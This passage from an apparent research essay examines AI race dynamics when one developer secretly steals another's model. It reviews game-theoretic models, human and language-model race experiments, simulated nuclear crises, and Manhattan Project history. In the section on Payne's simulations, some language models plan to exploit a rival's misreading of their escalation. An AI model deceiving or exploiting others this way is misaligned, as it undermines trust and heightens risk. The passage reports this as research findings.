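The theorem compares an informed player with an uninformed one facing the same rivals, so it does not show that thieves benefit when theft is common. If developers came to suspect theft routinely, they would all behave differently, and even a successful thief might do worse than thieves do now.

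Players who cannot put an exact probability on an event are also an exception. Liu considers players who work with a range of probabilities and choose the action with the best worst case. Evidence can widen such a range, an effect known as dilation, and a player may then prefer to have less information even if its rival would never have known about it. For example, an unclear sign of intrusion could leave a cautious developer less sure of its lead without revealing what had happened.

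### Telling the victim or telling everyone

Suppose an outsider, such as an intelligence agency, discovers the theft. In *On the value of information in a strategic conflict*, Kamien, Tauman and Zamir (1990) study such an outsider, which they call a maven. The maven does not play the game but has information that matters to the players, and it can steer them towards different outcomes by choosing what to reveal.

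The next table gives the results of four choices by the agency or the thief. It uses the earlier race with luck, with decisiveness 5 and enmity 1, in which the victim thinks it is 0.6 ahead but is actually level. Each row that adds secret knowledge is calculated by applying the best-response formula to the rival's previous choice.

| Who knows about the theft | Victim's safety | Thief's safety | Disaster risk | Victim's payoff | Thief's payoff |
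|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Only the thief | 0.70 | 0.57 | 38% | 0.24 | 0.37 |
| The agency tells the victim in secret | 0.50 | 0.57 | 47% | 0.30 | 0.23 |
| The thief secretly learns of the warning | 0.50 | 0.45 | 53% | 0.22 | 0.25 |
| The agency announces the theft to everyone | 0.40 | 0.40 | 60% | 0.20 | 0.20 |

A private warning helps the victim, as Neyman's theorem implies it must. The warning raises the victim's chance of winning from 35 to 60 percent and its payoff from 0.24 to 0.30. It also makes the race more dangerous, because the victim becomes less careful. If the thief then finds out about the warning, perhaps because it is still reading the victim's messages, the thief's payoff recovers a little and the risk rises again. Each secret discovery benefits the player who makes it and moves the race closer to the case in which everyone knows everything.

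The public announcement is the most dangerous choice, and it leaves both developers worse off than if the agency had said nothing. This fits Hirshleifer's point that giving everyone true information can make them all worse off. The difference between a private warning and a public announcement is even greater in the race without luck.

If the agency cares only about avoiding disaster, it should therefore keep quiet, but if it wants the victim to win, it should warn the victim and hope that the thief does not notice. The case for silence fails if the thief is always reckless, or if luck matters so much that evenly matched developers are fully careful anyway.

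A warned victim can also shut the thief out before the next AI model is copied, ask its government for help, or try to negotiate, none of which the race model includes. Some of these steps may require the victim to announce that it knows about the theft, since negotiation in particular would be hard otherwise.

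## Races over time: hidden progress, discovery and mistrust

In the race models described so far, each developer chooses its safety level once and cannot react to later events. Real developers see what their rivals release, guess what they are working on, and slow down or speed up in response. A developer that wrongly believes it is ahead may therefore find out while it can still respond. Several models that unfold over time examine how long a developer will hold back when it sees its rival's progress late or not at all. None of them includes a secret theft, so applying them to one takes some inference.

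### Falling behind without noticing

A firm can fall behind a rival without noticing. In *Private Information Acquisition and Preemption*, Bai (2022) studies two firms that gather evidence about whether a new technology will work before they launch it or drop it. Neither firm sees the other's evidence or decision, and the first to launch earns more. A firm without a rival would launch or drop the technology once its evidence reached a fixed threshold. With an unseen rival, a firm that starts out fairly pessimistic researches for a while and then launches at a random time, because the longer it waits, the more likely it is that the rival has already launched. If the firms start out more optimistic, they may do no research, even when it is free.

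Bai's firms know that they may already have lost. The victim of a secret theft does not consider this possible, so it should take its time, more like the firm with no rival. The comparison is loose, because a mistaken launch in this model hurts only the firm that makes it. But it suggests that a developer that knows it cannot see its rivals will test less than one that wrongly feels safe.

A firm can also misread progress that it does see. *Dynamic R&D Competition under Uncertainty and Strategic Disclosure* (2016) describes an earlier model by Choi of a two-stage race in which nobody knows how hard the first stage is. When one firm completes that stage, the other learns that the stage is easier than it had feared, which is good news for both. A firm whose work was stolen could likewise take the thief's success as a sign that the technology is easier than it had thought.

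### When stopping is final

In *Racing to Ruin*, Fudenberg and Koh ask how far two firms will push a dangerous technology before they stop. Both advance at the same constant speed, and a firm that stops can never start again. A firm's profit rises with its own technology and falls with its rival's. While either firm is still advancing, disaster can strike at a hazard rate that may grow as the technology improves. A disaster permanently ends both firms' profits. Once both firms have stopped, the danger is over and they keep earning from what they have built.

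Fudenberg and Koh prove that if each firm sees immediately when the other stops, the technology never passes a certain point. They find this point by imagining a firm that always thinks its rival is about to stop. This firm stops when the hazard of advancing further is at least as large as the proportional growth in profit it would get from doing so.

The imaginary firm knows exactly how advanced its rival is, but it keeps wrongly expecting the rival to stop. The victim of a secret theft, by contrast, is wrong about how advanced its rival already is. The two real firms in the model are rational and well informed, so they make neither mistake. The imaginary firm is used only to calculate the limit.

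The limit holds because a firm left alone at that point would choose to stop, so each firm knows that if it stops there, its rival will see this and stop too. There is also a lower limit, where a firm would stop if its rival had made no progress. In one of the paper's examples, firms compete for shares of a growing market. With one set of values, the lower limit is about 1.9 units of technology and the upper limit about 3.5, which implies a chance of disaster between 44 and 78 percent.

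The imaginary firm's mistake makes it advance further, because advancing looks more profitable if the rival is about to stand still. A firm that wrongly believes it is ahead should advance less. In the same example, advancing raises profit at a rate of 0.8 for a firm level with its rival, but at a rate of only 0.42 for a firm 2 units ahead, because that firm already has most of the market.

If the victim reasons like the imaginary firm and wrongly believes it is 2 units ahead, it stops at about 1.85. The thief, which is actually level and now races alone, stops at about 2.7, and the chance of disaster is 63 percent. If both had known they were level and had continued to the upper limit, the chance would have been 78 percent. This illustration is not in the paper, and it ignores what the victim expects a laggard to do after the victim stops. It agrees with the one-shot race, in which the victim's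 false belief that it led was often safer than common knowledge of the theft.

### Slow news and doubts about a rival

The upper limit depends on each firm seeing the other stop. Fudenberg and Koh next suppose that a firm learns its rival has stopped only after a random delay, and doesn't learn when it stopped. Until the news arrives, the firm cannot tell whether its rival is still racing. A firm that stops first loses ground during the delay and remains exposed to the danger its rival creates.

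If the average delay is too long, there is an equilibrium in which neither firm ever stops and disaster is certain, though there are others in which both stop. If news arrives fast enough, both firms eventually stop in every equilibrium, but each would prefer the other to stop first, so they push the technology past the original limit by an amount roughly proportional to the average delay.

In the paper's numerical example, endless racing becomes an equilibrium only if the delay averages more than 15 periods, even though a disaster would strike after one period on average if the firms kept racing. Stopping together is worth about 8.5 times as much as racing forever, so even a small chance that the rival will notice in time makes stopping first worthwhile.

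Mistrust does more damage. Fudenberg and Koh add the possibility that a firm is a "crazy type" that never stops, whatever its rival does. Each firm knows it is rational but assigns only a probability to its rival being rational. The next table shows what their formulas give for the same example, with an average delay of two periods.

| Chance that a rival is rational | What happens in equilibrium |
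|---|---|
| Below 9% | Neither firm ever stops, and disaster is certain |
| Between 9% and 17% | Rational firms may all stop at once or may never stop |
| Above 17% | Rational firms can still stop at once, and two of them are unlikely to race forever |

With low trust, a firm will not stop because its rival is too likely to keep racing. With medium trust, a firm will stop if it expects a rational rival to stop at the same time, but it will not stop first. With high trust, it will stop first if it thinks its rival might otherwise keep racing. If each firm has an even chance of being rational, the probability that two rational firms race forever is at most about 4 percent. Little trust is needed because endless racing is so much worse than stopping.

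Faster news about a rival does not always make cooperation easier. Suppose a rival has about an 8 percent chance of being rational. If news takes four periods to arrive on average, rational firms can agree to stop at once. If the average delay falls to one period, every equilibrium leads to disaster, because each firm is tempted to keep racing until it has confirmed that its rival has stopped. Cooperation becomes possible again only when the delay falls below about 0.56 periods, because stopping first is then worthwhile.

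Discovering a theft would probably reduce the victim's trust in its rival. With a two-period delay, if trust fell from 30 to 12 percent, the outcome would depend on which equilibrium the firms expected, and if it fell to 5 percent, disaster would be certain. The model does not quite cover this case, because its firms doubt each other equally and both know it. A victim that discovered a theft in secret would lose trust without the thief realising.

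### When firms can change speed

Fudenberg and Koh note that their upper limit no longer applies if a firm that has stopped can start again. Threats to resume could push the race past the limit or persuade firms to stop well before it. This qualification is important for AI because developers can usually resume work after a pause.

In *Cooperating Against Catastrophe*, Fudenberg and Koh let firms change speed at any time, up to a maximum of 1. There is no hazard while both firms' technology is at or below a safety threshold, which rises at a fixed speed, g. Above the threshold, the hazard depends on how far past it the leading firm has gone.

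Fudenberg and Koh compare two patterns of behaviour. In the racing pattern, both firms always go at full speed. In the pacing pattern, a firm that is behind races to catch up, and the leader waits for it unless the technology is too far above the threshold or the loss from waiting would be too great. When the two are level at the threshold, both advance at speed g.

A firm's own progress raises its profit at a rate of α, and its rival's progress lowers it at a rate of β. The hazard met while racing determines which pattern can be an equilibrium:

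| Effective hazard | Equilibria |
|---|---|
| Below (1 − g)(α − β) | Racing only |
| Between (1 − g)(α − β) and (1 − g)α | Racing and pacing |
| Above (1 − g)α | Pacing only |

The effective hazard is the constant hazard that would make racing from the threshold as valuable as it is under the real, changing hazard. If both firms race instead of pacing, their profits grow faster by (1 − g)(α − β), so even firms that could coordinate would rather race when the effective hazard is below this amount. A firm that slows down alone gives up growth of (1 − g)α, so it will slow down against a racing rival only if the effective hazard is above (1 − g)α.

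In one of the paper's examples, α is 2, β is 1 and g is 0.5, so the two boundaries are 0.5 and 1. At an effective hazard of 0.9, both patterns are equilibria. If its rival is committed to racing, the leader gets a payoff of 0.3448 by racing and 0.3396 by slowing down. Both firms would get more from safe pacing, but neither can bring it about alone.

In the 2013 race without luck, two developers that know they are level give up all safety. In the pacing pattern, by contrast, the leader expects its rival to catch up, and safe cooperation begins when it does. An open theft that brought a rival level might therefore do no harm to two firms that were already pacing, as long as the victim did not treat the theft itself as a reason to race.

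### Why hidden progress undermines restraint

Pacing works at intermediate hazards because a firm that speeds up expects its rival to do the same. That threat is weaker if internal progress stays hidden for a time before deployment. Fudenberg and Koh call this period the deployment lag, L, during which new capabilities bring neither profit nor danger.

Suppose both firms have been pacing and one secretly starts to race. Its rival continues to pace for a time L, then sees the first sign of the deception and races too. By then, the cheating firm has a lead of (1 − g)L, which it keeps because both now advance at full speed.

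Let B(L) be the cheating firm's payoff and P(0) the payoff from pacing forever. With a constant hazard, h, above the threshold, the paper's formulas simplify to

B(L) = (1 − E)/(r − α + βg + h) + E/(r − α + β + h)

P(0) = 1/(r − g(α − β)),

where r is the rate at which firms discount future profits and E = exp(−(r − α + βg + h)L). The fraction 1/(r − α + βg + h) is what cheating would be worth if the rival never reacted, and 1/(r − α + β + h) is what it would be worth if the rival reacted at once. A longer lag makes E smaller, which moves the payoff towards that of a cheat whose rival never reacts.

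The longest lag at which pacing survives, L\*, is the solution to

B(L\*) = P(0).

With the earlier values, an r of 3 and a hazard of 0.7, pacing is worth 0.40. Cheating is worth 0.37 if the rival reacts at once and 0.45 if it never does. The two are equal at a lag of 0.20 periods. At any longer lag, cheating is worth more and restraint collapses. The next table gives this break-even lag, L\*, for other hazards.

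| Hazard (h) | Longest lag that allows pacing |
|---|---|
| 0.4 | None |
| 0.6 | 0.09 periods |
| 0.7 | 0.20 periods |
| 0.8 | 0.35 periods |
| 0.9 | 0.61 periods |
| 1 or more | Any lag |

These periods are long, since the firms value a profit one period away at only 5 percent of the same profit today. When the hazard is low, racing is better than pacing whether or not the rival sees it. When the hazard is high, racing is too dangerous even if the rival never detects it. At intermediate hazards, only the rival's reaction deters a firm from racing, so a delay in that reaction matters most.

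The firms in this model know the length of the lag, but a victim could be wrong about it. Suppose the hazard is 0.7 and the victim thinks a rival can hide progress for 0.1 periods, when the true figure is 0.4. The victim paces because it thinks cheating would bring no gain. The rival, which knows the true lag, gains about 5 percent by racing. This example is an inference from the published formulas, which do not allow the firms to disagree about the lag.

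Theft could be harder to deter than ordinary hidden research. Firms in the model have a maximum research speed, so a hidden lead grows gradually, whereas stealing an AI system can close a gap at once. The model also optimistically assumes that undeployed systems are harmless, although a developer can use a powerful system internally long before releasing it. Fudenberg and Koh suggest letting outside evaluators follow a developer's internal research, which would shorten the lag, but evaluators could not reveal a stolen copy that the thief hid from them.

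### When a laggard deploys early

The two papers by Fudenberg and Koh concern how fast firms develop a technology, while the model by Stafford and colleagues concerns when a state will deploy one. That model has three levels of knowledge, and at the top level the technology is safe and always works. Below that level, a state runs a greater risk of disaster if it deploys the most powerful version it can build than if it deploys a weaker version it understands better.

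A laggard at the bottom level has no weaker version to deploy, so it can take only the riskiest option. Whether it does depends on its enmity multiplied by the performance of its current technology, where performance is the chance that a deployment ends the race, either by winning it or by causing a disaster. If this product is very low, no state deploys anything until the technology is safe. If it is somewhat higher, the laggard waits until it has caught up, and then both states deploy the weaker version. If it is high, the laggard deploys at once.

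Halving enmity therefore has the same effect as halving the performance of the laggard's technology. If either is low enough, the laggard will wait, however high the other is.

The victim of a theft may think that its rival is too far behind to gamble, when the rival has in fact caught up and has no need to. It is more worrying if the thief later uses its copy to move ahead while the victim is being careful. The victim then becomes a capable laggard, which in the model deploys early if enmity is high. A victim might do the same on learning that it had lost its lead, though this is an inference.

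### Discovery in the middle of the race

Published models support the first part of the victim's path, in which it holds back because its lead seems secure. In the model by Emery-Xu and colleagues, a competitor is more cautious when it is more likely to win. Tan (2026), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, argues that a leader will put safety first if reliable monitoring shows that its rival cannot deploy for a long time. Tan also predicts that a laggard may rush out an unsafe system if it learns that its rival is close to deployment. Tan does not prove either point in the model. Since the leader's caution depends on its confidence in its lead, a competitor that is wrongly confident that it leads should behave the same way.

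In the model, the victim also has a reason to hurry once it learns about the theft. A developer that thinks its own system is safer than its rival's gains more from deploying first. Tan calls this extra gain a "saviour premium" and sets it equal to the loss from a catastrophe multiplied by the difference in the two systems' chances of being safe. Suppose that loss is ten times the value of the prize. If the victim thinks its own system is 90 percent likely to be safe and the thief's copy only 70 percent, the premium is worth twice the prize. A victim could easily believe in such a gap if the thief stole its system but lacks its safety staff. The formula assumes that the rival will deploy immediately if the developer waits, so the reason to rush is weaker if waiting would let both sides improve their systems.

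No model above includes a developer that discovers its mistake partway through the race. The next table shows how such a discovery affects safety, using an extension of the earlier race with luck (decisiveness 5, enmity 1). The victim thinks it is 0.6 ahead but is actually level. Both developers build up their safety levels evenly over the race and cannot undo precautions already taken. At some point, it becomes common knowledge that they are level, and each chooses how careful to be from then on.

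| When both learn the truth | Victim's final safety | Thief's final safety | Disaster risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| At the start | 0.40 | 0.40 | 60% |
| Halfway through | 0.40 | 0.40 | 60% |
| After 80% of the race | 0.56 | 0.49 | 48% |
| After 90% of the race | 0.63 | 0.53 | 43% |
| Never | 0.70 | 0.57 | 38% |

Early restraint makes no difference to the final risk if discovery comes halfway through the race. By then, the victim has built up a safety level of 0.35 and plans to add the same amount again. After the discovery it adds only 0.05, reaching 0.40, the level it would have chosen if it had known from the start. If the discovery comes later, the victim has already taken more precautions than it now wants, and some of its earlier caution remains.

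In this calculation, a late discovery causes a sharper drop in care than early knowledge does, but never a higher total risk. This result depends on early precautions remaining useful. If they are mainly tests on models that the developers later replace, they could lose most of their value by the end of the race. The risk after a late discovery could then return to about 60 percent if the final precautions took as much time as the wasted ones.

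*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) models a race in which safety research keeps its value. The race runs from AI that can automate machine-learning engineering to AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. In an illustrative scenario, this takes 18 months at full speed, and three quarters of the total hazard falls in the last three months. A race that reaches those months in this scenario has a 65 percent chance of disaster during them. An extra year of safety research beforehand would cut this to about 31 percent, leaving aside any danger during that year. A late sprint is therefore less dangerous if a competitor that wrongly believed it was ahead had used the time for safety research that still applies, but the sprint also falls in the most dangerous part of the race.

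If developers behave safely when they know they are level, late discovery can be worse than early discovery. In the earlier example, with a decisiveness of 2 and an enmity of 1, there would be no risk if the victim discovered the theft at once. If the victim found out only after the thief had moved 0.5 ahead, the risk would be 8 percent, because the victim would then be behind and have a reason to cut corners.

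The pacing pattern can break down for a similar reason. Firms that are level pause until safety catches up if the technology is only slightly above the safety threshold, but they race if it is so far above that the wait would be too long. In the example with a hazard of 0.7, they pause only if safety can catch up within about 0.07 periods. A theft may therefore lead to a joint pause if the victim discovers it while the technology is still close to the threshold, but to a race if the victim discovers it later.

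The time available to respond also matters. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) models two countries that agree to pause AI development while their stocks of computing power keep growing. In the illustrative scenario, the follower is six months behind and would need 12 months of secret work to catch up with a leader that had stopped. It needs that long because most of its progress comes from copying the leader, which yields less as the gap closes. After two years of the pause, the capability gap is the same, but the follower has enough extra computing power to close it in 5.7 months.

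Espionage groups spend a median of about four months inside a network before they are detected. If the leader took that long to notice the secret work, it would have eight months left to respond at the start of the pause, but less than two months two years into it. If the follower stole the leader's model instead, it could close the gap at once, and the leader would have no time to respond before losing its lead.

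## Experiments: how people and AI models behave when ahead or behind

In the race models, a false lead can be fairly safe because a competitor that thinks it is well ahead takes more care. Researchers can test this assumption by giving players a real lead and seeing whether they become more careful. It is harder to test what happens when the lead is false, and none of the experiments below does so directly.

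### A race between people

In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) paired people online and asked each to run a company in a technology race. In every round, each player chose Safe, which moved their company forward one step, or Unsafe, which moved it forward one and a half steps. The race lasted at least five rounds, and each round from the fifth on had a 20 percent chance of being the last. The player with more steps won 100 points, worth £2, and tied players split the prize.

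Unsafe moves also paid slightly more in each round, but they exposed the winner to a setback that wiped out everything they had earned in the race. The chance of a setback rose in proportion to the share of rounds in which the winner had played Unsafe, up to a maximum of 10, 60 or 90 percent, depending on the group.

Mutual caution is hard to sustain under these rules, even at the 90 percent maximum. If both players choose Safe for nine rounds, they tie and get 59 points each. If one of them plays Unsafe once, that player wins outright, with a 10 percent risk of a setback, and averages about 99 points.

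Fernández Domingos and Han registered their hypotheses before collecting data. They expected people to play Unsafe less often at a maximum risk of 90 percent than at 60 percent, and people's willingness to take risks, measured in a separate gambling task, to influence their choices. The data supported neither hypothesis. From the second round on, participants played Unsafe 56 percent of the time at both risk levels. A 10 percent group, which the researchers added later, played it 64 percent of the time.

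Their main findings come from exploratory analyses, which they ran after seeing these null results. The main regressions cover 2,888 decisions by 338 participants. A rival's Unsafe move was the most reliable predictor of a player's own, with a coefficient of 0.607 in the fullest model. For a player who had just played Safe and was about level with the rival, the odds of playing Unsafe were 1.8 times as high if the rival had just played Unsafe rather than Safe.

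Being ahead also mattered, but the evidence is fragile. After a round in which both players had chosen Safe, each step of lead lowered the odds of an Unsafe move by about a quarter (coefficient −0.296, p = 0.048). When the statistical model left out the player's first-round choice, the coefficient was −0.238 and no longer statistically significant (p = 0.113). After a round in which the player had chosen Unsafe and the rival Safe, the published coefficients imply that each step of lead instead raised the odds of another Unsafe move by nearly a fifth. One likely reason is that Unsafe moves create leads, so people who often take risks tend to be ahead.

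The response to rivals is also less certain than it looks. In another model that accounts for some pairs being more reckless overall than others, the coefficient for a rival's Unsafe move falls to 0.282 (p = 0.057). Some of the apparent copying may therefore come from pairs in which both players would have taken risks anyway.

It is also unclear why players who were behind made Unsafe moves. Some may have been trying to catch up, while others may have given up on winning and wanted the higher payments for these moves. Only winners could suffer a setback, so a player with no hope of winning could collect those payments at no risk.

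Throughout the race, each player's screen showed both companies' true progress, and a setback hurt only the player who suffered it. The experiment therefore tests how people respond to a lead they believe they have, but not what happens when that belief is wrong, or how people behave when a winner's carelessness would also ruin the loser. Being ahead had only a weak effect, which is still relevant to false leads. If real leaders become only slightly more careful, a thief has to be nearly as reckless as in an even race, and the victim's false belief that it is ahead protects the world less than the race models imply.

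### The same race between language models

In *Humans Are More Diverse*, Pham, Nguyen-Lam and colleagues (2026) had seven language models play this race, each against itself. They also reanalysed the human data and reproduced the main coefficients to within 0.002.

They then trained a statistical model for each kind of player to predict the player's next move from five facts about the race. The last two columns of the table show how much the predictions depended on the gap between the players and on the rival's previous move.

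| Player | Unsafe moves in the first five rounds | Weight of the gap | Weight of the rival's last move |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 56% | 14% | 48% |
| GPT-5-nano | 17% | 44% | 4% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 22% | 4% | 51% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 33% | 0% | 43% |
| GPT-5.4-nano | 54% | 33% | 7% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 73% | 23% | 15% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 73–83% | 27% | 34% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 83% | 13% | 7% |

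GPT-5.4-nano played Unsafe about as often as people did, but its moves depended on different things. The weights need some caution because a factor that helped predict a move didn't necessarily cause it. Predictions of people's moves were only slightly better than guesses. The 43 percent for Claude Opus 5 is misleading because it played Unsafe almost always when the maximum risk was low and almost never when it was high. Both sides therefore moved together without needing to respond to each other.

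People also varied much more than any one model. Pham and colleagues sorted the races into eleven common patterns of play, and the human players produced all eleven. Every race by Claude Opus 5 fell into one of two patterns, both beginning with mutual Safe play.

In races with three to five players, GPT-5-nano behaved roughly as the race models predict. It played Unsafe 20 percent of the time when leading or tied for the lead, and 33 percent when last. GPT-5.4-nano's play hardly changed with position. It played Unsafe 84 percent of the time when leading or tied, and 87 percent when last. Instructions had a much larger effect than position. Describing the company's executive in the prompt as risk-loving instead of risk-averse raised the share of Unsafe moves by 50 to 98 percentage points, depending on the model, while position never made a difference of more than about 14 points.

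Some language models may lose track of who is ahead. Pham and colleagues quizzed a small, older model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, about the game. It correctly answered 97 percent of questions about the rules, but only 37 percent of questions about the current state of the race and 22 percent of questions about how a move would change it. A player that loses track of the score can wrongly believe it is ahead even without any theft. Pham and colleagues report this check only for Qwen, so it is unclear how well the seven models in the table followed the race.

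### Contests with true, false or no feedback

Few experiments have studied repeated technology races. Fernández Domingos and Han cite one earlier example, a patent-race game that Zizzo published in 2002. Most of the evidence on how contestants respond to learning how far ahead or behind they are comes from simpler contests of effort.

Ederer and Fehr's *Deception and Incentives* comes closest to comparing wrong information with none. In their laboratory experiment, 192 students played 15 rounds of a two-stage contest. In each stage, two contestants each chose an effort level from 1 to 100, and the computer added a random amount to each result. Higher effort cost more. The contestant with the higher total won the larger prize.

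Between the stages, some contestants learned nothing about the gap and others learned its true size. A third group received a report from another participant, the principal, who earned more when the contestants worked harder. The contestants knew that the principal could lie.

Contestants who learned the true gap behaved much as theory predicts. For each extra unit of gap, second-stage effort fell by 0.30 to 0.53 units, and it fell less for leaders than for laggards. Because luck played a large part in deciding who was ahead, this experiment is better evidence of how people respond to a lead than the AI-race experiment.

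The principals therefore had a reason to make contests look close. On average, the true gap was about twice the reported one. Some principals always reported a gap near zero, while others told the truth when lying would have gained them little. Contestants treated the reports as partly informative. For any given reported gap, they worked less than contestants who knew the report was true.

Effort in this group also fell over time. In the last three rounds, first-stage effort was almost 25 percent lower than in the other two groups, and second-stage effort was significantly lower too. Contestants who learned nothing worked hardest in the second stage, followed by those who learned the truth.

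Ederer and Fehr deliberately chose effort costs for which theory predicts less effort with true feedback than with none; with a simpler cost schedule, it predicts no difference. The low effort in the third group probably reflects distrust, since it appeared even in the first stage, before any report arrived. So even if effort stands for the safety that a developer gives up, the order of the groups does not justify concluding that unreliable information is the safest condition and no information the most dangerous.

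The false reports also differed from a false lead. Most understated the gap, so a leader who believed one would have thought its lead was smaller than it was. Contestants also knew the principal might be lying, so they were more like a developer with doubtful intelligence about its rival than one that is confidently wrong.

Outside the laboratory, confident leaders don't always ease off. *Tournaments, Contestant Heterogeneity and Performance* (Brox and Goller, 2024) analysed 4,776 professional darts matches from 2010 to 2020. The wider the gap in ability, the worse the weaker player did, as theory predicts. But stronger players did moderately better as the gap widened, although theory predicts that they would do worse. Brox and Goller suggest that strong players may choke under the pressure of a close match, or may try harder against a much weaker opponent because they would regret losing.

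A darts player gives up nothing by playing well, whereas contestants in the laboratory paid for effort and a developer gives up safety to gain speed. The darts results therefore do not contradict the race models, but they suggest another way in which a false lead could affect a developer. A team that feels secure may make fewer mistakes at the same speed, which would make its system safer. However, the favourites played worse when they were likely to face a stronger opponent in the next round, perhaps because they were already thinking about that match.

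### Misjudged rivals in simulated nuclear crises

Players in these contests had little chance to form a lasting wrong impression of a rival, but the language models in Payne (2026), *AI Arms and Influence*, did form such impressions and sometimes lost because of them. GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash played the leaders of rival nuclear powers in 21 games. Each turn, a model forecast its rival's next move, announced its own intended move and then chose an action, which could differ from the announcement. Both sides acted at the same time, and the side that escalated further gained territory.

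Payne scored the actions from −95 for complete surrender to 1,000 for all-out nuclear war. Nuclear threats began at 125 and the use of nuclear weapons at 450. When the models underestimated how far a rival would escalate, GPT-5.2 was off by an average of 135 points, Claude by 172 and Gemini by 179. All three averages are larger than the gap between no hostile action and a nuclear threat.

On average across all forecasts, GPT-5.2 underestimated its rivals by 43 points, Gemini overestimated them by 55, and Claude was almost unbiased. The models therefore did not share a tendency towards optimism.

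In one game, Claude was close to total victory with one turn left before the deadline. It had concluded from GPT-5.2's earlier restraint that GPT-5.2 was unwilling to use nuclear weapons. Claude noted in its written reasoning that desperation might change this, but still forecast only a nuclear demonstration, which scores 250. GPT-5.2 instead threatened a strategic nuclear strike, which scores 850, and won the game. Payne found that models in other games with deadlines also identified the danger but left it out of their forecasts. A victim of theft might likewise notice that a rival was progressing suspiciously fast and still plan as if the rival were behind.

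The simulation also randomly replaced some chosen actions with more aggressive ones and told only the side that had made the move. This happened at least once in 86 percent of the games. The escalation looked deliberate to the other side, and some models planned to exploit that misunderstanding. A thief whose rival does not know about a theft has a similar advantage, although these games hid intentions, not capability.

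Deadlines changed how much risk the models took. Against other models, GPT-5.2 lost all four games without a deadline but won six of eight with one, often by escalating sharply near the end. This resembles the late gamble that some race models predict a laggard will take. But the games with deadlines also used different scenarios, so the deadlines may not explain the whole difference.

These games are limited evidence about a development race. The forecasts were about a rival's next move, and the models received a description of both sides' forces at the start. Escalation was the way to win territory, whereas a developer with a large enough lead can win without cutting corners. The results make it more plausible that a competitor could keep a wrong view of its rival despite warning signs, but they provide no estimate of how a false lead affects the risk of disaster.

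### A direct test of a false lead

With a few changes, the AI-race game could test how players behave when a lead may be false. The leader would begin three steps ahead, but the rival might have copied its progress and drawn level. Each player would choose at the start how many of ten rounds to play Unsafe, so the leader couldn't find out midway whether it was really ahead. The setback would have to make both players lose everything, so that it represented a shared disaster.

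Researchers should assign starting positions at random, because otherwise habitual risk-takers would be more likely to lead. To study how people respond to their rank, *First-place loving and last-place loathing* (Gill, Kissová and colleagues, 2015) similarly relied on random differences in rank among people who had made the same effort.

Many economics laboratories do not allow researchers to lie to participants, so it is hard to give them a confident false belief. One solution is to tell leaders, truthfully, that there is a one in a hundred chance that their rival has copied their progress. The researchers would record the leaders' choices and pay them according to those odds. A second group would then play against the recorded choices, as rivals who had copied the leader's progress. These players would know that they were level with the leader and that the leader had thought copying very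 unlikely.

The next table gives the theoretical predictions for players who care only about their average winnings. The maximum risk is 90 percent, and the loser gets nothing, which corresponds to an enmity of 1. The payoff is a share of the prize.

| Condition | Leader's Unsafe rounds | Rival's Unsafe rounds | Disaster risk | Leader's chance of winning | Leader's payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
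| Real lead of three steps, known to both | 5 | 10 | 45% | 100% | 0.55 |
| False lead of three steps, and the rival knows it | 5 | 6 | 54% | 0% | 0 |
| Both know they are level | 10 | 10 | 90% | 50% | 0.05 |
| False lead, but the rival thinks the leader knows | 5 | 10 | 90% | 0% | 0 |

With a real lead, the leader needs five Unsafe rounds to be sure of beating a rival that plays Unsafe in all ten. A rival that has secretly caught up needs only one more Unsafe round than the leader to win. The disaster risk is 9 percentage points higher with the false lead than with the real one only because players can't play Unsafe for part of a round. If they could, the two risks would be almost equal.

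People would probably depart from these predictions. If leaders played Unsafe in eight rounds despite their apparent lead, a false lead would be almost as dangerous as a race in which both sides knew they were level. If rivals with a copy played Unsafe far more than they needed to, the assumption that thieves are careful would be wrong.

Comparing wrong information about the rival with no information would require another condition, in which leaders know their own starting position but only the range of their rival's. The rival would again have secretly drawn level. If starting positions vary by no more than about five steps, the most a player can gain by always playing Unsafe, the race models predict about the same disaster risk as with a false lead. If positions vary more widely, the models predict a higher risk with the false lead. Running the condition with both a narrow and a wide range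 would test these predictions.

The experiment would not need to be very large. In the AI race with human players, the share of Unsafe moves had a standard deviation of about 24 percentage points across participants. With similar variation, about 90 races in each condition would give an 80 percent chance of detecting the predicted 9-point difference between a real lead and a false one. The researchers could calculate the disaster risk in each race from the winner's choice rather than wait for rare disasters.

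In a longer version, the researchers could tell some leaders the truth halfway through the race. If those leaders then played Unsafe in most of the remaining rounds, the researchers could compare their total risk with that of leaders who knew from the start, to see how much their early caution had still reduced it.

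## Real races in which a competitor misjudged its position

Governments have misjudged their positions in real technology races, and declassified records show what some officials believed at the time. Emery-Xu and colleagues use several of these episodes to illustrate their model of races with luck. Many American officials feared a rival that was behind them during the Second World War and again in the late 1950s, but in the late 1940s they felt safe from a rival that was about to catch up, partly through theft.

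The false-lead calculation predicts that a leader cuts corners if it fears a close race and takes more care if it overrates its lead.

### The fear of a German bomb

The United States began the Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bomb, partly because it feared Germany would build one first. It sent the Alsos mission, a group of scientists and soldiers, into Europe just behind the invading armies to find out how far the Germans had got. According to *When the world's at stake*, a book review in War on the Rocks, the mission concluded that Germany was not ahead. Germany was in fact far behind, since its physicists never achieved a self-sustaining chain reaction, which the Americans had managed in December 1942.

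Emery-Xu and colleagues think uncertainty about Germany is part of the reason the US government put development of the atomic bomb ahead of safety. Their example is the physicist Edward Teller, who feared that a nuclear explosion could ignite the atmosphere and privately urged the government to wait for more calculations and tests. Scientists on the Manhattan Project showed that such a disaster was improbable, but some stayed worried until after the first test, Trinity.

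The dates count against a simple version of this reading. Germany surrendered in May 1945, and the Trinity test took place in July. The government knew by the time of the test that it was not racing Germany, yet it accepted whatever risk remained. Correcting the mistake about Germany did not restore caution because there were other reasons to hurry. The war with Japan was still going on, and the Soviet Union was a possible new rival. Alsos had already turned to keeping German scientists and equipment out of Soviet hands.

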